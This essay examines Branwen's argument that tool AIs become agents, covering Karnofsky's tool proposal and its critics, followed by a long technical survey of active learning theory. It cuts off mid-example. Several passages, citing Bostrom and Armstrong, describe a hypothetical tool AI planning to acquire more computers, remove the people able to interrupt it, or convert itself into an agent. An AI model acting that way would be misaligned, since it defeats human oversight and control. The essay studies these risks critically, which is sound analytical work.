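# Active learning and the argument that tool AIs become agents

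## What did the 2016 argument claim?

A tool AI computes and reports answers and leaves every action to people, while an agent AI chooses and carries out actions to pursue an objective. Since about 2011, people concerned about advanced AI have debated whether developers could avoid its worst risks by building only tools. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen (2016) argued that buyers would choose agents over tools because agents get things done, and that agents would also become more intelligent because acting helps a system learn.

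The second claim relies on the distinction between passive and active learning. In passive learning, a system learns from data it did not choose, such as a million photographs that people have collected and labelled. In active learning, the system chooses which data to obtain next. For example, it might search a million unlabelled photographs for the few hundred it classifies with least confidence, so that a person can label those first. Reinforcement learning, the usual method for training agents, rewards a system according to the outcomes of its actions, which makes actions with good results more likely. Branwen argues that a system that has learned to act through reinforcement learning can use the same ability for active learning, by deciding what it learns from.

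### Karnofsky's tool AI

The proposal that Branwen attacked came from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He developed it in emails with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype. Their published exchange, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), includes a sketch of the program in code. Karnofsky (2012), *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, stated the proposal more fully on 11 May 2012 (Branwen's essay misdates it to 2013). It criticised the institute, a research charity since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worked on giving powerful AI systems safe goals. One of its three main objections was that the institute had neglected the difference between tools and agents.

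Karnofsky's standard example was Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores each on distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. The driver can change the settings to get a different route or print the one shown, but the program never drives the car. Karnofsky described tools and agents as following two instructions, the first of which is the same for both. They calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given an existing data set D. A tool then summarises the calculation for its user, including A, its likely consequences and the next-best actions, while an agent executes A. Programmers can choose either second instruction wherever they can separate it from the calculation, which Karnofsky thought was possible for nearly all existing software. For example, Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could either speak its answer or list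 its candidate answers with a score for each.

The program in the 2011 code goes through a list of possible actions. For each action *a*, it uses the data D to predict the outcome, f(*a*, D), and scores how well that outcome matches what the user asked for, U(f(*a*, D)). It then reports the action with the highest score. Both D and the list of actions are fixed before the program starts. Karnofsky and Tallinn never agreed on whether the prediction function f could be safe. Karnofsky told Tallinn that the usual worries about such a system made no sense to him, except perhaps for a program designed to rewrite its own code or collect its own data.

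Karnofsky returned to data collection in 2012, in the objection that also circulated as a separate post, *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Some critics had told him that a tool must gather data to score its options, and that gathering data is already agent behaviour. He answered that a tool takes its data set, D, as given. It might have a short list of safe actions that its designers had approved in advance, such as Google queries. If more data would help, it could report what to collect, how and why, and people would decide. As they gained experience in a field, they could drop particular steps of review. A tool in Karnofsky's sense can therefore do a kind of active learning, as long as a person approves the data collection.

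Tallinn argued that anyone could turn such a tool into an agent by adding a simple loop that queries it and carries out its advice. He added that groups with competing systems would feel strong pressure to cut the time each system spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed that this pressure existed but doubted that it mattered, since he expected the first reckless owner of such a powerful system to win with or without such changes.

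### The early replies

Most of the replies concerned safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's best-known researcher, argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that the proposal sounds simple only when described in English. The code did not explain how the program would understand what the user wants, model the world, plan without examining every possible action, or explain the result. No program can score all the actions open to it, so any real planner takes shortcuts, and its answer depends on which plans are easy to find by search as well as on what the user asked for. People also cannot always check the report. If a system proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, they may have to take the prediction on trust.

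Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's picture of ordinary software. Computers reallocate memory without human input, cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He wrote that people notice the programs that require their input and overlook the far larger number that run without it, where getting human advice would take too much effort or add too little.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, first replied in *Tools versus agents* (2012) that the danger now lay in how the system summarized its plans. An efficient plan for a large goal would be a long list of commands that no reader could judge, so people would have to rely on the summary. Near the end he added, without developing the point, that an agent would be much more useful than a tool for plans that involve research and experiments.

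Two years later, in *Tools want to become agents* (2014), Armstrong gave a shorter argument. Suppose people ask a tool AI for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources they have. The AI is one of those resources, and a clever AI is an unusually effective one. So for almost any goal, a very good plan is to turn the AI into an agent with that goal, and this plan gets better as the AI gets cleverer. Armstrong called the argument "somewhat weaker" than an earlier one he had modelled it on. It assumes that an agent would be more effective than a tool, which Branwen later set out to show.

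The philosopher Nick Bostrom came closer to discussing learning in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that Branwen quotes at length. Bostrom imagines software that searches for a solution to a stated problem. If its search methods are sophisticated enough, the software may begin by planning which regions to search first, what data to gather, and how to use the available computers. It may then find plans that involve acquiring more computers or removing the people who could interrupt it. Bostrom warned that a tool might in this way come to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. Branwen drew a different conclusion from the passage, suggesting that if this kind of planning appears only at a high level of ability, nobody will reach that level without it.

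Karnofsky himself changed his view of tool AI in the year of Branwen's essay. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016), published on 6 September, summarised a longer Open Philanthropy document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. There he wrote that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. He still saw some potential in tools but thought it more likely than before that the approach would prove infeasible. His claim concerns how easy each would be to build and doesn't address which would be more intelligent once built.

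### Two arguments in one essay

Branwen accepted many of the safety objections, then asked whether tools could compete with agents at all. The "want" in his title is a figure of speech for pressure on the people who design, buy and use these systems. He gave two separate arguments that this pressure exists.

The economic argument starts from what buyers want. A person using an image classifier wants to find a particular photograph and doesn't care about the classifier's error rate on a standard test. An investor would rather have the profit than excellent advice about which share to hold for the next few microseconds, and a driver would rather arrive than read directions. An agent delivers these results, while a tool only helps the buyer get them. Human approval is also slow. If a supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, improving the algorithm can at most double the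 speed of the whole process. Branwen accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing at once may delay the shift to agents, but he expects buyers to choose agents anyway unless the agents are considerably worse.

That argument does not depend on how the systems learn. It would apply equally to an agent whose knowledge came entirely from a fixed data set that people had assembled.

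The intelligence argument is the more surprising one, and Branwen calls it the more important. Agents clearly benefit from predicting well, and he claims that the ability to act also improves prediction, even in a system whose only job is to predict. He includes a short proof that an agent can always at least match a tool, since it can decline to act, but most of his case rests on a survey of machine-learning research in which researchers repeatedly improved a system by letting it make some choice that had previously been fixed.

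### Five places where a system can act

Branwen sorts these choices by how far they lie from the core of the computation.

The innermost actions occur while a neural network processes a single input. A translation network with an attention mechanism can look back at the source sentence and give most weight to the words most relevant to the next word of the translation. Other networks control how long they compute, and spend more steps on hard inputs than on easy ones. Their designers have to penalize each step, because a network trained only for accuracy would compute for as long as it could on every input.

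Training involves a second set of choices. A network learns by gradient descent. It processes a small batch of examples, measures its error, and shifts each of its parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error. An engineer normally sets the size of the shift, called the learning rate. A second program can instead monitor training and raise or lower the rate, treating each setting as an action and the later fall in error as its result.

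The third level is data selection, which includes active learning. Branwen's example is a classifier trained on 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat. It will do well on its training data by labelling everything a dog, and more photographs from the same source will hardly help. An engineer could show it the cat more often or penalise mistakes about cats more heavily, but it would still have only one cat to learn from. It would be better if the system could request more photographs of cats, and better still if it could request whichever picture would teach it most, which might come from a pool of unlabelled images already on disk or from a search engine. Branwen cites work in which a program was trained by reinforcement learning to query YouTube for the videos most useful to a classifier.

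At the fourth level, the system designs networks. Engineers have long used automatic search to set a few quantities, such as the learning rate. Branwen sees no difference in principle between those settings and the number of layers in a network or the way its parts connect. One network can therefore generate a design for another, train it, measure its performance and generate a better one. He imagines a commercial service in which a customer uploads examples and the financial cost of each kind of error, and a top-level network searches for the design that best balances those costs against the price of computing.

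The last category is actions in the outside world. For example, a robot arm might have to learn to grip an object. People could train it on a large set of recorded random movements, but a successful grip needs a long sequence of precise movements, which the recordings probably would not contain. An arm that tries its best guess, observes the result and adjusts can gradually learn to grip. Branwen also gives the example of AlphaGo, the Go program that improved on human games by playing against itself.

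In this scheme, active learning is hard to separate from the levels on either side of it. A system that picks among images already on disk is doing almost the same thing as choosing examples for the next training batch. If it requests a new measurement, a person or machine has to make that measurement, and active learning becomes experimentation. Branwen links this to statistics, where a clinical trial whose results are analyzed as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial would need.

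Branwen uses the word "action" broadly, to include internal steps such as reweighting the words of a sentence or tuning a learning rate. A program that did these things would still count as a tool on Karnofsky's definition, because its only output is a report. Branwen replies that no sharp line separates an algorithm from its environment. He argues that many layers lie between the core of a program and the outside world, and that the more of them the program can model and control, the more it can do. He doubts that even Google Maps is purely a tool.

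He sums up the survey by ranking image classifiers from worst to best: those without attention, those with it, those that choose among their training images, those that can request specific kinds of image, those that can search the web for the most informative image, and those that receive rewards from their users. He constructed this ranking himself from well over a hundred separate papers, which he cites as examples of actions improving results. Such a collection does not show how often the same methods failed to help, or how much of the gain remains when one system combines them all.

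### Why acting should help so much

Branwen gives two reasons. The first is that most data carries little information. If a system already predicts one kind of case accurately, more examples of it add almost nothing, while one example of an unfamiliar kind may change a great deal. Data from people's ordinary work lacks some kinds of cases because competent people avoid gross mistakes. For example, networks trained only on human games of Go can respond badly when an opponent mirrors their moves, because mirroring is such a poor strategy that the games contain no examples of it or of the right reply. An agent that plays and explores will encounter such positions and learn how to answer them.

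Branwen's second reason is that the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length. An arm with ten possible movements at each of twenty steps has 10^20 possible sequences. A random sample will almost certainly miss the few that succeed, and if it does hit one, it will not hit it again. An agent's beliefs affect what it does next, so once it finds a promising sequence, it can repeat it, vary it and explore further along the same path. In his account, a tool gives its best guess from the data it has, and collecting more data in the same way mostly adds more of the same.

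The first reason applies to almost any learner, but the second is about learning to do things over many steps. It is much less obvious that the second applies to a system that recognises cats or predicts the next word of a text. Branwen uses both to support a single conclusion.

### The argument in four steps

Stripped of its examples, the intelligence argument runs as follows.

1. Choosing its own data makes a learner much better than it would be with data that it had no part in choosing.
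2. Choosing data well is a sequential decision problem, in which each choice affects the value of later ones, and the methods that train agents are the best way to solve such problems.
3. The best predictors will therefore be agents.
4. Competition will spread them.

Each step can fail without the others. Step 1 depends on the word "much", because the short proof about declining to act shows at most that an agent does no worse, and a small advantage would not drive tools from the market. Step 2 contains two claims, and one can hold without the other. A problem may be sequential in principle while a simple rule that picks whatever looks most informative now does nearly as well in practice as a trained agent. Step 3 assumes that the same system chooses the data and makes the predictions. Karnofsky's arrangement separates these roles, since people approve and fetch what the tool requests. A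 separate program could also select the data and then deliver a finished predictor that never acts. Step 4 needs the advantage to be large enough, after costs, for rivals to notice.

The intelligence argument and the economic argument also overlap at step 4, where they are easy to confuse. If companies come to sell agents in large numbers, that would support the economic argument but add very little support to the intelligence argument, because firms might be buying agents to save labour even if the agents got their knowledge from passive learning. Evidence for steps 1 to 3 has to come from comparing how well systems learn.

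Branwen concedes that systems that make these choices are harder to build and can take far more computation to train. They may need more data overall or less, because each component learns more efficiently but the added flexibility requires extra data. He calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, but the least bad way to learn to control something complex. He claims that in the long run, with enough data and computing power, the more agent-like system ends up ahead, and that the gap "probably grows" as data, computing power and task difficulty increase. This makes the argument hard to refute at any given date, because someone can always respond to a failure by saying that larger machines would succeed. Even the short proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless and enough time left to benefit from exploring.

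He also kept revising the essay for years, so some of what now looks like foresight was added later. He can't have written a passage before the works it cites appeared. Much of the research he cites on automated network design dates from 2017 to 2019. His remarks on YouTube's recommender rely on a May 2019 talk, and those on Pentagon papers about autonomous weapons describe events from the same year. A note on how hard it is to get good human ratings mentions GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The reading list includes Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which Branwen describes as arguing that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

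In a late addition that bears directly on step 1, Branwen writes that he had considered agent-like planning inside a tool mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could imitate agents. He adds that imitation is itself a form of reinforcement learning on a fixed batch of records. But GPT-3 had acquired the ability by predicting text from a collection it had no part in choosing.

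## How much can a learner gain by choosing its own data?

Branwen gives a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, because it can decline to act. The proof concerns the best possible agent, whereas the agent that a developer's training produces has to learn from data whether acting helps. Branwen assumes that it has enough data and time to do so, but in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* he does not estimate how much it needs. A system with a fixed amount of data might use much of it to learn when to act.

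The proof also doesn't establish how large the gain is. It would hold even if the gain were zero, and Branwen concedes that a reader could accept it and still think agents and tools are equally intelligent.

Theorists have proved more specific results for active learning. Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni (2007), in *A general agnostic active learning algorithm*, describe a method that never needs more labels than ordinary (passive) supervised learning and needs exponentially fewer for some problems. But Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2009), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, point out that some early active learners might never reach the best available classifier if no classifier fitted the data perfectly, even with unlimited labels. For example, an algorithm that permanently discards every classifier contradicted by a label will discard the best one as soon as it receives a wrong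 label.

Beygelzimer and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing which labels to request partly at random. Their algorithm is more likely to request a label where the remaining classifiers disagree strongly. If it labels a point that had a one-in-ten chance of selection, it counts that point ten times, which corrects for the similar points it skipped. They prove that the algorithm never needs many more labels than supervised learning does. An active learner can therefore have the "never worse" property, but only if it is designed to.

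### Searching by halving

Choice helps most when every answer eliminates half of the remaining possibilities. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 salt solutions lined up from weakest to strongest. Seeds germinate in every solution up to some unknown strength and in none beyond it. The learner has to find this cut-off by testing solutions, and each test gives a label, either "germinates" or "does not germinate".

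To place the cut-off exactly among the 1,000 solutions, a learner needs the labels of the two solutions on either side of it. If it tests solutions in random order, it needs about 667 tests on average to reach both, and about 950 for a 90% chance. A learner that chooses its tests can start with the middle solution. If the seed germinates there, the cut-off must lie in the stronger half, so the learner next tests the middle of that half, and it keeps halving the range this way. The cut-off has 1,001 possible positions, counting the two ends, and ten halvings can separate 1,024, so ten tests are always enough.

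Settles (2010), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, gives the general rates for this problem. If the learner may get a share ε of future cases wrong, passive learning needs on the order of 1/ε labels and active learning needs on the order of log(1/ε).

Both rates follow from a short calculation. Suppose a passive learner puts its cut-off at the weakest solution in which a seed failed. Its error will be at most ε if at least one of its *m* random tests fell in the strip just above the true cut-off that contains a fraction ε of all cases. The chance that every test missed the strip is (1 − ε)^*m*, or about e^(−ε*m*), which falls to 5% when *m* is 3/ε. An active learner can collect the same 3/ε solutions without testing them, line them up by strength, and search by halving, which takes about log₂(3/ε) tests. For an error of 1%, the passive learner needs 300 tests and the active learner 9,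 and for an error of 0.01% they need 30,000 and 15. Each tenfold cut in the error multiplies the number of tests the passive learner needs by ten and adds three or four to the number the active learner needs.

The active learner still had to collect 30,000 solutions. It reduced only the number of labels needed, which matters less when the data already contains the labels, as in predicting the next word of an existing text.

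The same improvement can carry over to more flexible classifiers. Theorists measure the flexibility of a class of classifiers by its VC dimension, *d*, which for a flat boundary is roughly the number of quantities needed to describe the boundary. Settles reports a 1997 result by Freund and colleagues that active learning reduces the labels needed from about *d*/ε to about *d* log(1/ε), under an assumption about how likely each classifier is beforehand. Branwen quotes both improvements from Settles's survey. The survey follows them with a worst case for linear classifiers, in which active learning needs on the order of 1/ε labels and so gains nothing.

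### When an answer rules out very little

The worst case can occur in just two dimensions. In an example from Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (2005), the data lie on the circumference of a circle, and a straight line separates positive points from negative ones. Suppose the line cuts off a small slice containing a fraction ε of the points, and only those points are negative. About 1/ε such slices fit around the circle without overlapping. If the learner asks about a point and finds it positive, it rules out only one of these slices. It has to check about half of them to have an even chance of finding the right one, so it needs on the order of 1/ε labels, however it chooses its points.

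A large slice doesn't cause this problem. If it covers a tenth of the circle, thirty random labels will almost certainly hit it, and two binary searches will then find its edges. The gain from choosing data therefore depends on the size of the slice, which is part of what the learner is trying to find out.

Dasgupta generalizes this with a measure he calls the splitting index. It is based on the pairs of classifiers that are still possible and that differ by more than the permitted error. A good question eliminates many of these pairs whatever the answer. If the best questions are guaranteed to eliminate a fraction ρ of them, the learner needs at least about 1/ρ labels and at most about *d*/ρ. The fraction ρ is one half in the salt example and about ε for the smallest slices of the circle. Good questions may also be rare, and then the learner has to look through a great many unlabelled points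 to find one.

Later results were more encouraging. Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman (2008) proved that active learning always helps in the limit, often exponentially, even in problems where earlier work seemed to rule it out. This is compatible with Dasgupta's example, in which the slice shrinks along with the permitted error. If the slice stays the same size while the permitted error shrinks, finding it takes a fixed number of labels, and the learner can then proceed by halving. Hanneke (2012), in *Activized Learning*, went further for data without labelling errors, showing that a passive learning algorithm can be converted into an active one that eventually needs fewer labels. It may take many labels for this advantage to appear, since the learner doesn't know how small its slice is.

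Rare cases become harder to find as the number of dimensions, *d*, grows. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2025), in *Active Learning of General Halfspaces*, studied flat boundaries through a cloud of normally distributed points. If the boundary passes through the centre, a learner can find it to within error ε with about *d* log(1/ε) chosen labels. If the boundary lies so far to one side that it cuts off only a few points, a learner that picks from a pool of existing points needs at least about *d*/ε labels, the passive rate, unless the pool is exponentially large in *d*. In many dimensions almost any two points lie nearly at right angles as seen from the centre, so finding one rare point barely helps to find the next. The learner has to find about *d* of them before their average shows the direction of the boundary.

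The gain returns when the learner can make up its own points and ask for their labels, which Diakonikolas and colleagues liken to performing experiments. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of labels needed falls from *d* times 1/ε to *d* plus 1/ε. This fits Branwen's ranking, which puts a classifier that can request specific images above one that picks from images on disk. But the remaining 1/ε comes from finding the first rare examples, and it disappears if somebody supplies a few from an existing data set. In Branwen's example of 99 dogs and one cat, a person with a folder of cat photographs could do the most demanding part of the exploration.

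A learner that makes up its own questions also needs someone who can answer them. Settles describes a 1992 experiment in which a neural network learning to read handwriting generated its own characters for people to label. Many were meaningless hybrids of real characters, and nobody could identify them.

### When answers are unreliable

The discussion so far has assumed that every label is correct and that some available classifier fits all of them. Kääriäinen (2006), in *Active Learning in the Non-Realizable Case*, examined what happens without those assumptions. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, summarise his results and illustrate the main obstacle with a problem that contains only one point.

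The label of this point is random, like a coin toss, and is positive with probability either ½ + ε or ½ − ε. To decide which label is more common, the learner needs on the order of 1/ε² labels. Choosing its own queries doesn't help, because there is only one point to query. Telling a coin that lands heads 51% of the time from one that lands heads 49% of the time, with 95% reliability, takes about 6,800 tosses. If the difference were a tenth as large, it would take a hundred times as many.

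The obstacle remains even with perfect labels if no available classifier is right everywhere. Suppose two classifiers remain, and each is right on about half of the cases where they disagree, scattered among the rest. To find out which is right slightly more often, the learner has to sample those cases, much like polling a close election. Kääriäinen proved that the 1/ε² limit applies here too. He concluded, as quoted by Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy, that "exponential savings should not be expected in realistic models of active learning".

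Milder noise reduces the saving far less. If an assistant in the salt experiment misrecords one result in ten at random, the learner can repeat each test a few times and take the majority result. The search then takes several times as many tests, but each round still halves the remaining possibilities, so the learner keeps the exponential saving. The saving shrinks more when the two labels are almost equally likely in many cases, or when the classifier cannot represent the true pattern.

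Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy recovered the large savings by changing the task slightly. They let the classifier answer "don't know" for a penalty slightly below the average for a random guess, for example 0.49 of an error instead of 0.5. The learner then doesn't have to use up labels on cases where the two answers are almost equally likely. With this option, exponential savings are possible wherever they would be possible without noise.

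Later work gives a fairly exact limit on the gain for a classifier that must always answer. Let η be the error rate of the best classifier in the class. Beygelzimer and colleagues strengthened Kääriäinen's result and showed that an active learner may need about *d*η²/ε² labels to get within ε of that rate, while a passive learner needs about *d*η/ε². Ignoring constants, the active learner needs at least a fraction η of the passive learner's labels. If the best classifier is wrong 10% of the time, choosing data can cut the labels about tenfold at most, and if it is wrong 1% of the time, about a hundredfold.

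Nearly two decades later, Hanneke (2025) first proved, in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning*, that a learner can always achieve a saving of this kind with noisy labels. For every class of classifiers, the main term in the number of labels is smaller than in passive learning by a factor proportional to η. Demanding greater precision does not increase this proportional saving. Branwen claims that the gap between agents and tools probably grows with more data. It grows without limit in the salt example, but with noisy labels it levels off unless better models also reduce η.

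The noiseless rates are therefore a poor guide to most practical problems. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) likewise limits exponential gains to fairly simple classes of classifier, such as linear ones, and favourable kinds of noise. As a rough guide, a learner gains enormously from choosing its data when a typical answer would be trustworthy and would split the remaining possibilities into roughly equal halves. It gains much less when nearly every answer is "nothing here" or when experts would disagree about the answer.

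Practical results fit this. In one experiment Settles presents, a program learned to tell messages about baseball from messages about hockey. After 30 labels, it reached 81% accuracy when it chose the messages it was least certain about, and 73% when the messages were chosen at random. That gain is useful, but it does not amount to a different order of intelligence. Settles writes that active learning reduced the number of labels needed in most published results, but warns that researchers may have left failures unpublished. He also cites cases in which it needed more labels than random choice. For instance, a program that picks a whole batch at once by taking the highest-scoring examples can do much worse than random choice, because those examples may all contain the same information.

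He describes another drawback that rate formulas leave out. A data set that one model has chosen suits that model. If engineers later switch to a different kind of model, the data may be less useful to it, while a random sample would serve both equally well.

### Choosing everything in advance

A learner can choose all of its data before seeing any of it. A statistician, for example, can choose good sites for twenty weather stations before the first reading comes in. Statisticians call this a fixed design, and they call a plan that changes as results arrive an adaptive design. The difference matters to the argument that tool AIs become agents, because a person can approve a fixed design once and carry it out without consulting the system again.

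In the salt experiment, the whole gain comes from choosing each test based on the earlier results. Ten tests chosen this way find the cut-off exactly, while ten tests at fixed, evenly spaced strengths only narrow it to a range of about 90 solutions. A fixed plan would have to test all 1,000 solutions to be sure of finding it.

Gaussian models with known parameters are at the other extreme. The unknown quantities follow a joint normal distribution, and the learner knows in advance how strongly they are correlated and how noisy the instruments are. Suppose its uncertainty about the temperature of a room has variance *v*, and its thermometer has error variance *s*. After one reading, the variance is 1/(1/*v* + 1/*s*). If *v* and *s* are both 4, it falls to 2, whether the thermometer shows 5 degrees or 35. The temperature shown changes the estimate but not how uncertain it is.

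The same holds for many rooms at once. Let Σ be the table of variances and covariances, *B* the rooms with thermometers and *A* the rooms without. The remaining uncertainty about *A* is Σ_AA − Σ_AB Σ_BB⁻¹ Σ_BA, where Σ_BB includes the instrument noise. This formula doesn't include the readings, so the learner can work out how informative every set of thermometers would be before it installs any. The best fixed plan is therefore as good as the best adaptive one, though good placement may still be far better than random placement.

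This result depends on the learner knowing the parameters and aiming only to reduce uncertainty. If it doesn't know how quickly the correlation between rooms falls with distance, it will learn something about this from early readings, which may change where the next thermometer should go. If its goal is to find the hottest room, a high reading in one corner is a reason to look nearby.

Many real experiments lie between the two extremes. Suppose a trial compares two treatments, and the standard deviation of results is three times as large under the first as under the second. The comparison is most precise when three quarters of the patients get the first treatment, and this split needs a fifth fewer patients than an even one to reach the same precision. Researchers who know both standard deviations beforehand can fix that allocation at the start; otherwise they can begin with an even split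 and adjust it as results come in. Branwen writes that adaptive designs can gain 50% or more over naive ones such as even allocation, but he accepts that a fixed trial is ideal when the groups vary equally and the researchers want equally precise estimates of each. Gains of this size are constant factors, much smaller than a reduction from 30,000 labels to 15.

### Learning from one's own mistakes

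An agent's mistakes also give it data that nobody selected. Suppose a program learns to drive by copying recordings of a good driver. In situations like those in the recordings, it makes a mistake at each step with probability ε. Its first mistake takes it slightly out of lane. The good driver was never in that position, so the recordings don't include it, and the program's next action is a guess that may take it further off course.

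In the worst case, every step after the first mistake is also wrong. Adding up the steps lost for each possible position of the first mistake gives an expected loss of up to about ε*T*²/2 steps, where *T* is the number of steps in the task and ε is the chance of a mistake at each step. Branwen credits this quadratic growth to a 2010 paper by Ross and Bagnell, and cites it when discussing Go programs that meet moves no human would play. If the chance of a mistake at each step is one in a thousand, a task of 100 steps loses about 5 steps on average and a task of 200 steps loses about 19. A program that always recovered immediately would lose 0.1 and 0.2 steps.

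More recordings of the same driver reduce ε, but the loss still grows with the square of the task's length, because the new recordings are also free of mistakes. Real tasks come closer to this worst case when mistakes are harder to correct. A car in a wide lane can drift a little and come back, but a robot that drops a glass cannot undo the damage.

This reason for letting a system act does not apply to a program that classifies photographs, because mislabelling one photograph does not affect which one comes next.

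The driving program lacks examples of being slightly out of lane and getting back. To collect them, it has to drive, on a road or in a simulator, and get feedback on the right response, such as a person saying what a good driver would do from there or a reward for returning to the lane. Its own mistakes take it to the positions missing from the recordings, so it does not need a selection rule.

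## Does choosing data make a system an agent?

In his second step, Branwen argues that choosing data well is a sequential decision problem and that the methods that train agents solve such problems best. The first claim is close to true by definition. The second depends on how much a system loses by greedy selection, which means picking whatever looks best now without planning later picks.

### Scoring one experiment

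A selection rule needs a score for each possible experiment. Theorists most often use expected information gain, an idea that goes back to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley. Let θ be the unknown, *x* an experiment and *y* its result. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits: a fair coin toss has one bit, and a choice among eight equally likely options has three. The score is

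EIG(*x*) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | *x*, *y*)],

which is the uncertainty now, minus the average uncertainty after the experiment. The average covers all the results the system thinks possible, weighted by how likely it thinks them.

Suppose a machine has one faulty part. It is part A with probability 1/2, part B with probability 1/4, and C or D with probability 1/8 each, so the uncertainty is 1.75 bits. A mechanic can inspect A, run a check that covers C and D together, or run a quick check of A that gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time.

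Half the time, inspecting A finds the fault and leaves no uncertainty. Otherwise B, C and D remain with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which is 1.5 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 bits, so the inspection gains 1 bit. The same calculation gives 0.81 bits for the check of C and D and 0.19 bits for the quick check of A. The rule therefore picks the inspection. If the mechanic reports that A works, the system completes the round by updating its probabilities and scoring the remaining tests again.

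A second form of the formula shows why the quick check scores low. Expected information gain also equals the uncertainty about the result minus the uncertainty about the result that would remain if θ were known. The quick check's result is as hard to predict as the full inspection's, but 0.81 bits of that uncertainty come from error in the check itself. A rule that considered only how unpredictable the result is would rank the quick check, the full inspection and a coin toss equally.

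### A series of experiments

*Deep Adaptive Design* (Foster, Ivanova and colleagues, 2021) treats a whole series of experiments as one decision problem. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the record of experiments and results so far, the action is the next experiment, and the reward is the information gained in that round. A policy is any rule that maps the record to the next experiment. The paper proves that the expected gain from the whole series equals the sum of the expected gains in each round, so a system that maximises its total reward also learns the most overall.

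Greedy selection maximises each reward separately. Foster and colleagues illustrate the drawback with a line from 0 to 1 that must be cut twice to make three pieces as even as possible. A greedy cutter starts at 1/2, the best single cut, and then has to cut one of the halves, leaving pieces of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The best cuts are at 1/3 and 2/3. The cutter learns nothing between the two cuts, so a plan fixed in advance does as well here as any adaptive one. A system can look ahead without adapting to results, or vice versa.

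In this vocabulary, every way of choosing data is a policy, even following a printed list of experiments regardless of the results. The first half of Branwen's step is therefore correct, but it implies little about what kind of system is needed.

Lookahead also takes a lot of computation. If 100 tests are available, each with two possible results, greedy selection computes 100 scores in each round. A program that examined every sequence of five tests and results would consider 200^5 sequences, or 320 billion. Planning programs can use shortcuts, but the number of sequences grows so quickly that it matters a great deal whether planning is needed at all.

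### When greedy selection is enough

Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, give a condition under which greedy selection is provably close to the best possible policy. In one of their examples, someone installs sensors one at a time to monitor a region. Some sensors fail, and the installer sees whether each one works before placing the next. A sensor adds less when more of the others are running, because its neighbours may already cover the same ground.

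The condition, adaptive submodularity, is a form of diminishing returns. It requires that a pick's expected benefit never rises as the system makes other picks and sees their results. The main theorem also requires that no pick has a negative expected benefit. If both hold, greedy selection achieves on average at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the value the best policy achieves with the same number of picks.

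This number follows from diminishing returns. Suppose the best policy would reach a value of *V* with *k* picks, and greedy selection has so far reached *v*. Following the best policy from here would bring the total to at least *V*, so its *k* picks add at least *V* − *v*. Because returns diminish, none of those picks will be worth more later than it is now, so the best pick available now is worth at least (*V* − *v*)/*k*. Greedy selection takes that pick, so each round closes at least 1/*k* of the remaining gap to *V*. After *k* rounds the gap is at most (1 − 1/*k*)^*k* of *V*, which is 25% for two picks, 35% for ten, and never more than 37%.

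Greedy selection guarantees 86% of the best policy's value if it makes twice as many picks. In many settings, a few extra measurements take fewer resources than a planner. Golovin and Krause add that, under standard assumptions about what computers can calculate quickly, no fast algorithm can guarantee more than 63% on all problems of this kind with the same number of picks as the best policy. That limit also applies to trained agents, although an agent may do better on the problems it was trained on.

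Expected information gain does not always meet the condition. In the example of the faulty machine, checking C and D had an expected gain of 0.81 bits at the start. Once the mechanic has found that A works, the probability that the fault is in C or D rises to 1/2, and the expected gain from the same check rises to 1 bit.

A different score avoids this difficulty by measuring how much of the original probability a test is expected to eliminate, instead of counting bits. By that measure, the score for checking C and D falls from 0.375 to 0.25 after the inspection, as the condition requires. If tests have two outcomes, make no errors and cost the same, both scores are highest for the test that divides the remaining probability most evenly, so the choice of test doesn't change. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) gives the resulting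 guarantee for tests without errors. The average number of tests is at most ln(1/*p*) + 1 times the smallest possible, where *p* is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. Under the same kind of assumption, no fast algorithm can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

The halving search in the salt experiment is an example of this. The greedy choice is to test the middle solution each time, which takes ten tests, and no policy could use fewer. The largest gains in the theory of active learning therefore come from choosing one question at a time, without planning ahead.

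### When the first step looks worthless

Greedy selection fails when one piece of information is useful only in combination with another. Suppose a system wants to know the value of T, which is either 0 or 1 with equal probability. A screen behind one of eight doors shows T. The screens behind the other seven show random digits that never change. A map shows which door is the right one but gives no information about T. The system has time to look at two things.

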